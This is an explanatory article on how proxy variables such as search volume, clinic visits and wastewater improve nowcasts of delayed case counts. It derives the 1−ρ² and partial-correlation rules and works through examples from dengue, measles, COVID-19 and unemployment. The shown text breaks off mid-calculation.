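# Proxy variables in nowcasting: how correlation and noise decide what they add to estimates of case counts

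## What is a nowcast, and what can a proxy add to it?

A nowcast is an estimate of a quantity that already exists but whose final value is not yet known, such as the number of people who fell ill with influenza this week. The events have happened but the records are late, whereas a forecast concerns events still to come. Economists nowcast gross domestic product and inflation (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023, *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*). The methods for nowcasting counts come from insurance, where companies had to set money aside for accidents that had happened but that customers had not yet claimed for. Epidemiologists adopted these methods for AIDS in the 1980s and 1990s and now use them for many infectious diseases.

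The target, Y, is the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Z is the information the analyst already has, mainly past counts and partial reports for recent weeks. A proxy, X, is a series that is correlated with the target and arrives sooner, such as internet searches for flu symptoms or visits to clinics. The baseline is a nowcast that uses only Z, and a proxy is worth adding only if it improves on that baseline.

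*Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* (Susong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) divides the delay in official counts into two stages. The first runs from infection to the patient's arrival at a clinic, including the incubation period and the time taken to decide to seek care. In the second, the record passes through laboratories and through local, national and international agencies. The paper's data came from the Pan American Health Organization's dengue database, which covers 46 countries and territories. Reporting was delayed in 91.4% of countries, and a week's count took 13.9 weeks on average to settle. For other diseases, the delay ranges from days for influenza to years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It* (Tariq, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

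Agencies revise published counts as late records come in, a process called backfill. The version of a dataset that was available on a given date is called a data vintage. Many agencies overwrite old vintages, so Susong and colleagues had to download the dengue database repeatedly to see how the counts had grown.

### The reporting triangle

Reporting delay predictably makes counts for the latest weeks too low, so an outbreak that is still growing can appear to be fading. The usual correction starts from a table called the reporting triangle. The invented example below shows this table at the end of week 5, in a setting where every case that is ever recorded is recorded within two weeks.

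| Week of occurrence | Reported the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 23 | 7 | 80 |
| 2 | 52 | 29 | 9 | 90 |
| 3 | 66 | 32 | 12 | 110 |
| 4 | 72 | 36 | ? | 108 |
| 5 | 60 | ? | ? | 60 |

Cases probably fell by about a sixth in week 5. The fall looks like nearly half in the last column because the week 5 count is less complete than the week 4 count. Weeks 1 to 3 are complete, and 168 of their 280 cases, or 60%, were reported in the week they occurred. If week 5 follows the same pattern, the 60 cases reported so far are 60% of the total, so the expected total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. By the same reasoning, 90% of week 4's cases have been reported, so its expected total is 108 / 0.9 = 120.

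*Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2025) turns this arithmetic into a software package. The package also uses the incomplete rows to estimate the shares, and it handles zeros separately, since zero divided by any share is still zero. It estimates the uncertainty of its nowcasts by rerunning the method on past dates and comparing the results with the reports that came in later. Health agencies in Massachusetts, the Netherlands and the United States publish nowcasts on their dashboards, but Johnson and colleagues find that most potential users still show uncorrected figures or cut off the latest weeks, which matter most.

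### Measuring the error

Suppose the final counts are 114 for week 4 and 108 for week 5. The nowcasts of 120 and 100 were 6 too high and 8 too low. Mean squared error is the average of the squared errors, (36 + 64) / 2 = 50. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling and gives one large error more weight than several small ones. Root mean squared error is the square root of the mean squared error, about 7.1, and is easier to read because it is in units of cases.

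A good nowcast also comes with a range. A 95% prediction interval should contain the final count 95 times in 100, and interval coverage is the proportion of times it does. The intervals are too narrow if coverage is well below 95%, and wider than they need to be if it is well above.

### When the early reports are not enough

The correction divides the number of cases reported so far by the probability that a case has been reported, so when that probability is small, random variation in the reports is magnified. Suppose 100 people fall ill and each case independently has probability p of being recorded in the first week. The estimate then has a standard deviation of √(100(1 − p)/p). This is about 8 cases when p is 0.6, but about 49 when p is 0.04, because each report then adds 25 cases to the estimate.

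A figure of 4% is realistic. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), which tested a model called NobBS, found that an average of 4% of dengue cases in Puerto Rico were recorded in the week of onset. Those counts include a case only after a laboratory result. The share was 82% for the paper's other test series, influenza-like illness in the United States, which clinics report electronically based on symptoms alone.

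NobBS models the expected number of reports for week t at delay d as the underlying level of disease in week t multiplied by the probability that a case takes d weeks to be reported. It estimates the delay probabilities from recent data and assumes that the logarithm of the disease level follows a random walk, so each week's estimate starts from the previous week's level and new reports move it up or down. Past counts therefore help keep the estimate stable when early reports are scarce. An older method that McGough and colleagues used for comparison relied on the delays alone, and it could produce a dengue nowcast in only 55% of weeks because no cases had yet been reported in the others.

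NobBS was still far less accurate for dengue than for influenza-like illness. With each week's error taken as a fraction of that week's true count, its root mean squared error was 0.60 for dengue and 0.074 for influenza-like illness. The errors in cases, 37.6 and 988, are not directly comparable because the average weekly counts were 48 and 14,000. For influenza-like illness, the older method had slightly smaller point errors than NobBS, but its 95% intervals contained the final count in none of the 170 weeks. The NobBS intervals were much wider and contained the final count every week.

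In two weeks of the dengue series, one in August 1998 and one in August 2010, first-week reports jumped by 16 and 17 cases after typically changing by two or three in the previous ten weeks. NobBS greatly overestimated the total before correcting it a week later. Simply dividing the reports by 0.04 would have turned 16 extra reports into 400 extra cases, about as many as in the worst weeks of the series.

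The other difficulty is that the share changes over time. McGough and colleagues concluded that nowcasting is hardest when few cases are reported at first and delays vary a lot. To test this, they took real influenza counts and gave them an artificial first-week share that changed at random from week to week. The relative error of NobBS rose from 0.074 to 0.302. The experiment does not fully isolate variability, because the artificial shares were also much lower on average than the real 82%, but real data also suggest that variability is a problem. Stoner and Economou (2019), in *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data*, found that the first-week share of dengue cases in Rio de Janeiro fell throughout 2011 and was lowest at the start of 2012, when a larger outbreak was beginning, which is the worst time for it to fall. If the true share drops from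 60% to 40% and the analyst still divides by 0.6, 100 cases will be estimated as 67. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* states that ignoring such changes "can severely bias" the result.

When the partial reports are few or erratic, Z provides little information about the current week beyond what last week's level implies. A proxy arrives by another route, so it may contain information that Z lacks.

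### Measles in South Carolina

Between October 2025 and March 2026, South Carolina reported 997 measles cases, the largest outbreak in the United States in about 30 years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran a nowcast without a proxy on the state's case records, using the date each patient's rash appeared and the date the health department learned of the case. *Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission Trends During a Measles Outbreak* (Miller, Routledge and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Reporting was fast compared with dengue. The median delay was two to three days, and 92.8% of cases were reported within two weeks.

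On 19 December the records held 146 cases and seemed to show a decline. The nowcast estimated a total of 158, with a 90% interval of 118 to 215, and indicated that the outbreak was probably growing. The final count for that date was 170. Partly because of this estimate, the state kept its staffing high over the holidays and began to hire. The nowcast was better at showing the outbreak's direction than its size. Its central estimate closed only half of the gap between the recorded and final counts, and its interval was so wide that the lower end was below the number of cases already reported.

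In early January cases surged and reporting fell behind. On 6 January the records contained 25.7% of the cases that had occurred in the previous 14 days, down from 76.5% two weeks earlier. The nowcast raised the cumulative count from 223 to 249, but the true figure was 424. The 90% intervals for daily counts contained the final value on 10 of the 14 days, and a week later on only 8. Reporting and interval coverage then recovered, though the model was late to detect the decline that followed the peak of 13–14 January. According to CDC's *Partnerships*, a summary from September 2026, nowcasting can add value in a measles outbreak when reporting is timely, of high quality and stable. Reporting was not stable in early January, and the model had no second source of data. Nobody tried adding a proxy, so it is unknown whether one would have improved the estimates.

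### Three faults in a count

A count can be wrong in ways other than delay, and a proxy that helps with one fault may not help with another.

Later reports fill in an incomplete count. NobBS and the measles nowcast both estimate the count that will eventually be reported. This target is practical because that count becomes available after a few weeks or months, and anyone can then check the estimate against it.

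Under-reporting leaves the true number of cases unknown even after the official count is final. Some infected people have no symptoms, others stay at home, and some records never leave the hospital. Becker's Hospital Review's *South Carolina measles admissions ‘vastly underreported’* (2026) relays a ProPublica report on missing hospital admissions in the same measles outbreak, and no correction for delay can restore an admission that a hospital never reports. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) treats the recorded count as a random draw from an unobserved true count, with a reporting rate that can vary by place and time. But a final count of 100 fits 125 cases reported at a rate of 80% as well as it fits 1,000 cases reported at 10%. Stoner and Economou show that their model cannot separate the two without outside information, such as a prior estimate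 of the overall reporting rate.

Random errors, such as entering a case twice or filing it under the wrong disease or week, can make a count too high or too low. Halliday (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical modelling frameworks for correcting reporting delays in disease surveillance*, points to a week in the Brazilian state of Amapá with 400 hospital admissions for severe respiratory illness not attributed to COVID-19, when other weeks in the period had mostly stayed below 200. The figure may be an administrative mistake, but it may also be a real surge, because admissions were peaking across the country at about that time. An uncorrected mistake is part of what the nowcast has to predict if the target is the eventual count, but if the target is the true number of cases, the mistake is noise that leaves that week's true number uncertain. Over many weeks such errors tend to average out, unlike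 under-reporting.

### What makes a proxy early

A proxy can be early because it reflects an earlier moment in the illness, or because its records travel faster.

- **Search volume** has both advantages. People look up their symptoms before they see a doctor, if they see one at all, and the search company can count the queries almost at once. The data cover only people who are online and use the chosen terms, however, and Halliday notes that news coverage can raise searches among the healthy. Google has closed two disease-tracking projects of this kind, Google Flu Trends among them.
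- **Clinic and emergency visits** come later in the illness, but staff record the complaint on the day and nobody waits for a laboratory. This is the main reason for the contrast between 82% and 4% in the two series that McGough and colleagues studied.
- **Helpline calls** tend to come soon after the first symptoms, and the telephone system logs each one as it happens.
- **Intensive-care admissions** occur late in an illness. They are useful where hospitals count their beds every day and the target is slower still, such as deaths or a full count of admissions.
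- **Wastewater** carries virus that infected people shed, often from early in the infection and whether or not they ever take a test. It therefore bears on the true number of cases more directly than on the reported one.

One official count can also serve as a proxy for another. In Germany, one of the models that Wolffram and colleagues compared used confirmed COVID-19 cases to estimate hospital admissions not yet reported.

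The usual measure of how closely a proxy follows its target is the correlation, ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1 the two series rise and fall together in a perfect straight-line relation, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 the relation is perfect but one falls as the other rises. Two series can be highly correlated even if they differ greatly in size, such as ten thousand searches and fifty cases. The benefit to the nowcast is the gain, the share of the baseline's mean squared error that the proxy removes. If a proxy cuts the mean squared error in the example above from 50 to 40, the gain is 20%, although the root mean squared error falls by only about 11%, from 7.1 cases to 6.3. A simple rule connects the correlation to the gain, which is smaller than most people expect.

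## How much error does a proxy of a given correlation remove?

A proxy whose correlation with the target is ρ can remove a fraction ρ² of the mean squared error, so a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 can remove only a quarter of it. Oppenheim and Verghese (2010) derive this standard result of estimation theory in *Estimation with Minimum Mean Square Error*.

### Deriving the rule

An analyst who has no proxy and knows only the target's mean, μ_Y, and variance, Var(Y), minimizes the mean squared error by guessing the mean every time. The mean squared error then equals the variance. If weekly cases average 500 with a standard deviation of 100, guessing 500 every week gives a root mean squared error, or typical error, of 100 cases.

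Now the proxy arrives, and the analyst looks for the best straight-line estimate, Ŷ = aX + b.

1. Choose b so that the errors average zero. If they averaged anything else, shifting every estimate by that amount would reduce the mean squared error. This gives b = μ_Y − aμ_X, so the estimate is Ŷ = μ_Y + a(X − μ_X). The analyst starts from the target's mean and adds a multiple of the proxy's deviation from its own mean.
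2. Write the mean squared error in terms of a. The error in one week is (Y − μ_Y) − a(X − μ_X). The average of its square is Var(Y) − 2a Cov(X, Y) + a² Var(X), where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is the average product of the two deviations.
3. Find the a that makes this smallest. The expression is a parabola in a, and its slope, −2 Cov(X, Y) + 2a Var(X), is zero when a = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so a = ρσ_Y / σ_X.
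4. Put this a back into the mean squared error, which becomes Var(Y) − Cov(X, Y)² / Var(X) = Var(Y)(1 − ρ²).

*Linear MMSE Estimation of Random Variables*, a page from an online probability course, has the same algebra with X and Y swapped. Oppenheim and Verghese also give a geometric version, in which the deviations of X and Y are two arrows from one point and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The best estimate is the perpendicular projection of the Y arrow onto the line of the X arrow, and the error is the remaining side of a right-angled triangle. Pythagoras's theorem then gives 1 − ρ² as the fraction of Y's variance that remains as error.

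Suppose searches for flu symptoms average 10,000 a week with a standard deviation of 2,000, and their correlation with cases is 0.6. Then a = 0.6 × 100 / 2,000 = 0.03 cases per search. In a week with 12,000 searches, the estimate is 500 + 0.03 × 2,000 = 560 cases. Searches are one standard deviation above their mean, but the estimate is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean for cases, because part of any unusual search figure is usually noise. The typical error falls from 100 cases to 80. An analyst who assumed that cases were also one standard deviation above their mean would estimate 600, and the typical error of this method is 89. When the correlation is below 0.5, this method has a larger typical error than ignoring the proxy.

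### What is left of an error of 100 cases

| Correlation ρ | Gain (ρ²) | Typical error left, in cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 95 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 87 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 80 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 60 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 14 |

Halving the typical error requires cutting the mean squared error to a quarter, so ρ² must be 0.75 and ρ about 0.87. Most of the reduction in error comes at high correlations. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 removes another 30 cases of error, about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.7. The sign of the correlation makes no difference, so a proxy with a correlation of −0.8 removes as much error as one with 0.8.

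The baseline in this table is a constant guess, which is very weak. A real baseline already uses past counts and partial reports, so how much error a proxy removes depends on its partial correlation with case counts, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for that information.

### The rule as signal and noise

Suppose the proxy, in suitable units, is the target plus unrelated noise: X = Y + W. Let S be the signal-to-noise ratio, Var(Y) / Var(W). The covariance of X and Y is then Var(Y), because the noise has nothing to do with the target, and the variance of X is Var(Y) + Var(W). It follows that

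ρ² = Var(Y) / (Var(Y) + Var(W)) = S / (1 + S),

and the share of the mean squared error that remains is 1 / (1 + S).

If signal and noise have equal variance, S is 1, the correlation is 0.71 and the gain is 50%. Halving the typical error requires three times as much signal variance as noise variance. S is 4.3 at a correlation of 0.9 and 49 at a correlation of 0.99, so getting from 0.9 to 0.99 means removing more than nine tenths of the noise variance, which is why correlations near 1 are valuable and rare.

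Oppenheim and Verghese also consider two proxies that each equal the target plus noise of the same variance. If the two noises are unrelated, the proxies together leave 1 / (1 + 2S) of the mean squared error. When S is 1, one proxy leaves half of the error and two leave a third, so the second helps less than the first even though it is just as good.

### When the rule holds

A straight-line estimate leaves at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the mean squared error. No curve can do better if X and Y are jointly normal, but in other cases one can. Oppenheim and Verghese give the example of an antenna whose angle is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, measured by an instrument that adds noise anywhere between −2 and 2. S is 1/4 and ρ² is 1/5, so the best straight line leaves 80% of the mean squared error, while the best estimate of any shape leaves 75%. That estimate is zero for every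 reading between −1 and 1, because all angles are equally compatible with those readings, and changes only for more extreme readings. A disease proxy that barely responds in ordinary weeks but climbs in large outbreaks would also call for a curve.

The rule describes an average over all weeks. The straight line is the best one for the data as a whole, but it may be a poor choice in a particular week, such as the peak of an epidemic.

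The analyst must also know the coefficients a and b, which depend on the two means, the proxy's variance and the covariance. In practice, the analyst must estimate them from past data, which adds error. The relation must also be stable, because last year's covariance is only useful if the proxy still follows the target in the same way.

### A test in a series that evolves

Weekly or monthly counts are not separate draws around a fixed mean. This month's level grows out of last month's, and a sensible baseline makes use of that. Schiavoni, Palm and colleagues (2020), in *A dynamic factor model approach to incorporate Big Data*, simulated a series of this kind to find out how much proxies add to it. They were working on unemployment, but the model would suit any count with a smooth trend. It has five parts:

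- **Observed figure:** the level L_t plus noise.
- **Level:** L_t = L_{t−1} + R_{t−1}, last month's level plus last month's slope.
- **Slope:** R_t = R_{t−1} + η_t, last month's slope plus a random shock.
- **Common factor:** f_t = f_{t−1} + u_t, a hidden series that also moves by random shocks.
- **Proxies:** 100 series, each a multiple of the common factor plus noise of its own.

The proxies are linked to the target only through the correlation ρ between the two shocks, η_t and u_t. The researchers set ρ to seven values from 0 to 0.99 and ran 500 simulations of 150 periods each. In the last third of each run, they estimated the current level and slope after the current proxies had arrived but before the current figure had. They re-estimated the model's parameters every period from the data available by then. The baseline was the same model without proxies, which can only project the previous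 month's estimates forward. They measured error against the true level and slope, which are known in a simulation.

The table gives the mean squared error with the proxies as a multiple of the baseline's. Values below 1 are improvements.

| ρ | 1 − ρ² | Slope | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.044 | 1.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.017 | 1.024 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.941 | 1.006 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.806 | 0.971 |
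| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.588 | 0.901 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.427 | 0.837 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.198 | 0.718 |

The error falls steadily as the correlation rises, but much less than it would under the simple rule. At a correlation of 0.8, the rule leaves 36% of the mean squared error, but in the simulation 59% remained for the slope and 90% for the level. The typical error in the level therefore fell by only about 5%. The estimate of the level did not improve until the correlation was somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

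### Why the gains are smaller

This is partly because ρ here is the correlation between this month's shocks, and the shock is only one of two sources of uncertainty about the slope. The other is the slope's past values, which the analyst knows only from noisy figures. If the coefficients are known and the baseline has been running for a long time, the model's equations give a mean squared error for the slope of 2.41, of which 1.41 comes from uncertainty about the past and 1 from the new shock.

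A proxy with ρ = 0.8 removes 64% of the uncertainty about the new shock, which is 0.64 of the baseline's total error of 2.41, or 27%. Using the proxy every month also improves the estimates of past slopes, which lowers the inherited part of the error from 1.41 to 0.61. Adding the 0.36 left from the new shock gives a total of 0.97, or 40% of the baseline's error, compared with 36% under the simple rule.

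Proxies improve the estimate of the level less because the level has no shock of its own. This month's level is last month's level plus last month's slope, so a shock to the slope this month changes the level only next month. This month's proxies therefore contain no direct information about this month's level. Earlier proxies help by improving the estimate of last month's slope, but they don't reduce the noise in the figures the analyst uses to estimate last month's level. With ρ at 0.8 and everything known, 59% of the level's mean squared error remains.

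These figures of 40% and 59% are still well below the 59% and 90% in the simulation, so most of the shortfall must have another source, most likely estimation. The researchers had to estimate the common factor, its links to the 100 series and ρ from at most 150 periods. In a follow-up, *Time-varying state correlations in state space models*, Schiavoni, Koopman and colleagues (2021) note that data are much less informative about correlations of this kind than about means or variances.

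The row for ρ = 0 fits this explanation. An analyst who knew that the proxies were unrelated to the target would ignore them, and the ratio would be exactly 1. The model had to estimate the relationship from the data, and the error rose by 3% for the level and 4% for the slope. At ρ = 0.2, both errors were still about 2% above the baseline. The 2020 paper states that the error "does not deteriorate" at low correlations and concludes that the method is robust to useless proxies. The loss is small enough to make that a reasonable description of the risk, but useless proxies did make the estimates slightly worse.

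The researchers also tried two harder versions. In the first, half of the 100 series had no connection to the common factor. This raised the ratios only slightly at ρ = 0.99, from 0.198 to 0.208 for the slope and from 0.718 to 0.744 for the level. Fifty relevant series are still enough to recover one factor because their separate noises largely cancel. In the second version, all the series were relevant but most were much noisier, with noise variances between 0.5 and 10 instead of 0.5 throughout. The ratios at ρ = 0.99 were then 0.299 for the slope and 0.823 for the level. At ρ = 0.6 the level's ratio was 0.994, so a fairly strong correlation barely improved the estimate of the level.

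### From British to Dutch unemployment

The idea of linking a proxy to the target through their shocks comes from Harvey and Chung (2000), *Estimating the underlying change in unemployment in the UK*. Their target was the underlying monthly change in unemployment, which corresponds to the slope in the simulation. The official measure of British unemployment came from a survey and had sampling error. Their proxy was the claimant count, the number of people claiming unemployment benefits.

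According to the fitted models, a model of the survey series alone had a root mean squared error about 10% lower than simple differences between survey figures. Adding the claimant count reduced it by a further 50%. If that is 50% of the remaining error, the gain in mean squared error is 75%, which is what the simple rule gives for a correlation of 0.87. With data that were not seasonally adjusted, the model with the claimant count was roughly 40% better than annual differences. Waiting for the next month's claimant count improved the estimates by about another 10%.

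Schiavoni and colleagues applied the approach to the Netherlands, where Statistics Netherlands estimates monthly unemployment from a household survey. They had data from January 2004 to May 2019 and made nowcasts for the last three years. Besides the claimant count, they used Google searches for terms such as "job search" and "unemployment benefits". The target was true unemployment, which nobody observes, so they estimated the accuracy of each nowcast from the model's own variances. The results therefore show how much the model's estimated uncertainty fell, which is a good guide to its real accuracy only if the model is right.

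By this measure, the claimant count reduced the mean squared error for total unemployment by 17%. A common factor from 39 selected search terms reduced it by 11%, and the two together reduced it by 22%. For the slope, the search factor reduced the error by 30% and the claimant count by only 2%.

The timing of the data probably explains the difference. Each month's claimant count arrives the following month, at the same time as the survey. When the nowcast is due, the available claimant counts can improve the estimates of past slopes, which feed into the current level, but they contain no information about the current shock. Search data for the current month are already available by then. The two proxies' estimated correlations with the slope's shocks were nearly the same size, about 0.9, so correlation alone would not have shown which proxy was better for which purpose.

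The results from search data depended heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. When they used 162 search terms without first selecting the relevant ones, the estimated correlation was only 0.2 in absolute value and not statistically significant, and the error for total unemployment fell by 4%. With the selected monthly terms, the nowcasts were less accurate with two common factors than with one. Weekly search data were noisier than monthly data, and their correlations with shocks to the slope were mostly too weak to distinguish from zero.

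Statistics Netherlands added the claimant count to the model behind its official unemployment figures in 2014, when the two series were moving closely together. That relation changed in February 2015, when new rules let people keep receiving benefits for up to two months after finding a job, so the claimant count included people who were no longer unemployed. The model still assumed the old relation, and its estimates for the second quarter of 2015 were systematically higher than those of the model without the count.

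The estimated correlation could not adapt in time. Schiavoni, Koopman and colleagues cite an earlier simulation by van den Brakel and Krieg in which the estimate took more than a year to reflect such a change. Statistics Netherlands had expected the new rules to disturb the relation. In June 2015 it dropped the claimant count and revised the figures it had published from March to May. It was still publishing its figures without the count in early 2021.

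## Why can a highly correlated proxy add little?

Flu searches rise and fall with flu cases every winter, but last week's case count already shows roughly how far the season has progressed. A proxy is useful only to the extent that it explains the baseline's remaining errors, and it can correlate highly with the target without explaining any of them.

Teams at Google and Yahoo showed that search volume was strongly correlated with CDC's influenza figures, which took one to two weeks to appear. Soon afterwards, *The Future is Yesterday* (Goel, 2009) reported that the two latest available weekly figures predicted the current week slightly better than the current week's searches did. A model that used both was only slightly better than past figures alone. *What Can Search Predict?*, a post on the same blog, gives the example of Cold Bay, Alaska, where predicting "cloudy" every day is right 97%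 of the time because the town has only about ten sunny days a year.

### The partial correlation

The 1 − ρ² rule gives the gain over a real baseline when it is applied to the part of each series that Z cannot explain.

1. Predict Y from Z with a straight line. What is left over, e_Y, is the baseline's error.
2. Predict X from Z in the same way. What is left over, e_X, is the part of the proxy that the analyst could not have worked out from Z.
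3. Use e_X to predict e_Y. The rest of X depends only on Z, which the baseline has already used, so it cannot help.
4. By the rule, this removes a share of the baseline's mean squared error equal to the squared correlation between e_X and e_Y.

That correlation is the partial correlation, written ρ_XY·Z. Its square is also known as the partial R², which RDocumentation's *compute_partial_r2* defines as the fall in the sum of squared errors divided by the sum before the predictor was added. This is the same quantity as the gain. When Z is a single series, such as last week's count, the partial correlation depends only on the three ordinary correlations:

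ρ_XY·Z = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_YZ) / √((1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_YZ²))

Suppose the proxy has a correlation of 0.90 with the target and 0.90 with last week's count, and last week's count has a correlation of 0.95 with the target. The product in the numerator, 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, is the correlation the proxy and the target would have if last week's count were their only connection. The actual correlation is only 0.045 higher. The denominator is √(0.19 × 0.0975) = 0.136, so the partial correlation is 0.045 / 0.136 = 0.33. Squaring it gives a gain of 11%, whereas squaring the raw correlation would give 81%.

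If weekly cases have a standard deviation of 100, the typical error is 44 cases with the proxy alone, 31.2 with the baseline alone, and 29.5 with both.

The result is very sensitive to the correlation between the proxy and Z. In the table, the baseline's correlation with the target is always 0.95.

| Proxy with target | Proxy with Z | Partial correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 56% |
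| 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 18% |

In the second row, the proxy equals the target plus noise unrelated to Z. In the third row, the proxy resembles last week's count more closely than it does in the second, perhaps because people search more after reading last week's figures. The proxy in the last row adds more than the one in the worked example, even though its raw correlation is only 0.50. Small errors in the three correlations can change the partial correlation a great deal, so computing it from the data is safer than using published correlations rounded to one or two digits.

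Search data can still improve estimates when the model already includes past counts. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, adding Google Flu Trends to a model of past flu levels cut the mean absolute error by 14.4% in the data used to fit the model. On new data, it cut the error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on how much past data the model was fitted to. If the root-mean-square error fell by the same proportions, the mean squared error fell by about 27%, 29% and 78%. The proxy and the target were the same throughout, so the gain depends on more than the choice of those two series.

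### How the gain shrinks as reports arrive

The partial reports in Z become more informative every day. Suppose again that the proxy is the target plus independent noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of S. Let v be the share of the target's variance that the baseline leaves unexplained. The baseline has reduced the signal that remains to be found from Var(Y) to v Var(Y), but the noise in the proxy is as large as ever. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore vS instead of S, and the gain is

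vS / (1 + vS).

If the correlation is 0.8, S is 0.64 / 0.36 = 1.78. The table shows what such a proxy adds at different stages of reporting, assuming weekly cases have a standard deviation of 100.

| Variance left by the baseline | Gain | Typical error without proxy | Typical error with proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no reports in) | 64% | 100 | 60 |
| Half | 47% | 71 | 51 |
| A quarter | 31% | 50 | 42 |
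| A tenth | 15% | 32 | 29 |

The raw correlation is 0.8 in every row, but the proxy removes 40 cases of error without other data and fewer than three when the reports have already removed nine tenths of the variance. The same proxy should therefore help much more with dengue in Puerto Rico, where early reports are scarce, than with influenza-like illness in the United States. It should also help more with estimates for the current week than for the week before. A model that combines proxies with partial reports can adjust for these differences automatically.

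*When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?* (Ferrara and Simoni, 2019) shows this happening within a single quarter. It nowcasts euro-area growth for nine quarters from 2014 to early 2016, using search data alongside opinion surveys and industrial production. Search data were useful in the first four weeks of a quarter, before any official data on that quarter existed. From the fifth week, their contribution quickly vanished, although the first industrial production figure did not arrive until the ninth. The pattern also held with data vintages. The search series were not especially highly correlated with growth, so their early value came from being the only current information. However, the model left out data from earlier quarters, which probably makes the search data look more useful in the early weeks than they would against a baseline that used past growth.

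### Shared seasons and trends

Two series that depend on the time of year will be correlated even if they have no other connection. Suppose the season accounts for 80% of the variance in both flu cases and sales of snow boots, with the same pattern over the year, and the remaining variation in the two series is unrelated. Boot sales then add nothing to a baseline that includes the time of year, even though their correlation with flu cases is 0.8, which would suggest a gain of 64%. A shared trend has the same effect, since any two series that grow steadily over several years will have a high correlation.

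Many search series follow the calendar closely. Shimshoni and colleagues, cited in Choi and Varian's *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, found that simple seasonal methods could predict search volume very well for a substantial number of terms. Once the baseline accounts for the season, such a proxy may have little left except noise.

Comparing week-to-week changes removes most of the season and trend. It is also closer to the task, because an analyst who knows last week's count needs to estimate only the change since then. Suppose weekly cases have a standard deviation of 100, the week-to-week change has a standard deviation of 30, and the proxy equals the case count plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 30. The correlation between the levels is 0.96, which suggests a gain of 92%. The correlation between the changes is 0.58, which suggests a gain of 33%. The true gain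 over a baseline that uses last week's count is about 50%. The estimate from changes is too low here because each change in the proxy contains two weeks' noise, but it is much closer to the true gain than the estimate from levels.

In Germany, wastewater data correlated highly with COVID-19 hospital admissions but did not improve forecasts of them. Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, compared the amount of virus in sewage with admissions from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The rank correlation was 0.81, and it rose to 0.86 when they compared each wastewater value with admissions eight days later. They then forecast admissions seven days ahead in 68 test periods. The best model was ARIMA, a standard time-series method, using only past admissions. Its average error was 4.76%, compared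 with 5.42% when wastewater data were added, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

Wastewater data seemed to help the weaker models. Adding it cut the error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, from 8.54% to 6.62%, but ARIMA without wastewater data was still more accurate. Anyone who tested only the random forest would have concluded that wastewater data was useful.

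Radermacher and colleagues suggest that wastewater and admissions were redundant, citing the strong correlation between them. But a strong correlation with the target is desirable, and wastewater is redundant only if past admissions already provide the same information. Wastewater may also have added little because the number of treatment plants in the data varied between 28 and 133, or because ARIMA estimated its coefficients from only 70 days at a time. The test also assumed that past admissions were complete up to the day of the forecast. Real reporting delays would have weakened the baseline, and wastewater might then have improved it.

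In New York State, wastewater data improved forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions despite a much lower correlation. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations* reports a statewide correlation of 0.415 between wastewater and admissions ten days later. The alternative was to predict admissions from case counts, which had become less reliable during surges and after home testing expanded in August 2021.

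### Lead time

A correlation is usually computed once both series are complete, so it does not show whether the proxy would have arrived in time. A proxy's head start is its lead over the target, plus the target's reporting delay, minus the proxy's own delay.

A proxy's correlation with its target can rise while its lead shrinks. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a study by Hegazi and colleagues of wastewater in Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada. Before mass vaccination, the correlations with COVID-19 hospital admissions were 0.81 and 0.68, and wastewater led admissions by 10 to 14 days. Afterwards, the correlations rose to 0.95 and 0.84, but the lead fell to three or four days.

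Suppose laboratory results for wastewater take a week and hospitals report admissions two days late. Before vaccination, the wastewater results would then have arrived five to nine days ahead of the admissions they were supposed to predict, but afterwards they would have arrived one or two days behind. The proxy with the higher correlation would have been nearly useless. An analyst can avoid this mistake by correlating the target with the latest proxy value available on the day of the nowcast.

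### Estimating the partial correlation

For each past week, the analyst needs the final count and the data vintages of Z and the proxy that were available on the day of the nowcast. Final versions of Z contain reports that nobody had at the time, so they make the baseline look too good. Final versions of a proxy that is backfilled make the proxy look too good, and it is hard to know in advance which effect will be larger.

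To estimate the gain from adding the proxy, we can regress the final counts and the proxy separately on Z, then square the correlation between the two sets of residuals. Z should include the season if the season matters.

One year of weekly data gives only a rough answer. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation r uses the Fisher transformation, artanh(r), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − k − 3), where n is the number of weeks and k is the number of variables in Z. For the earlier example, r is 0.33, n is 52 and k is 1:

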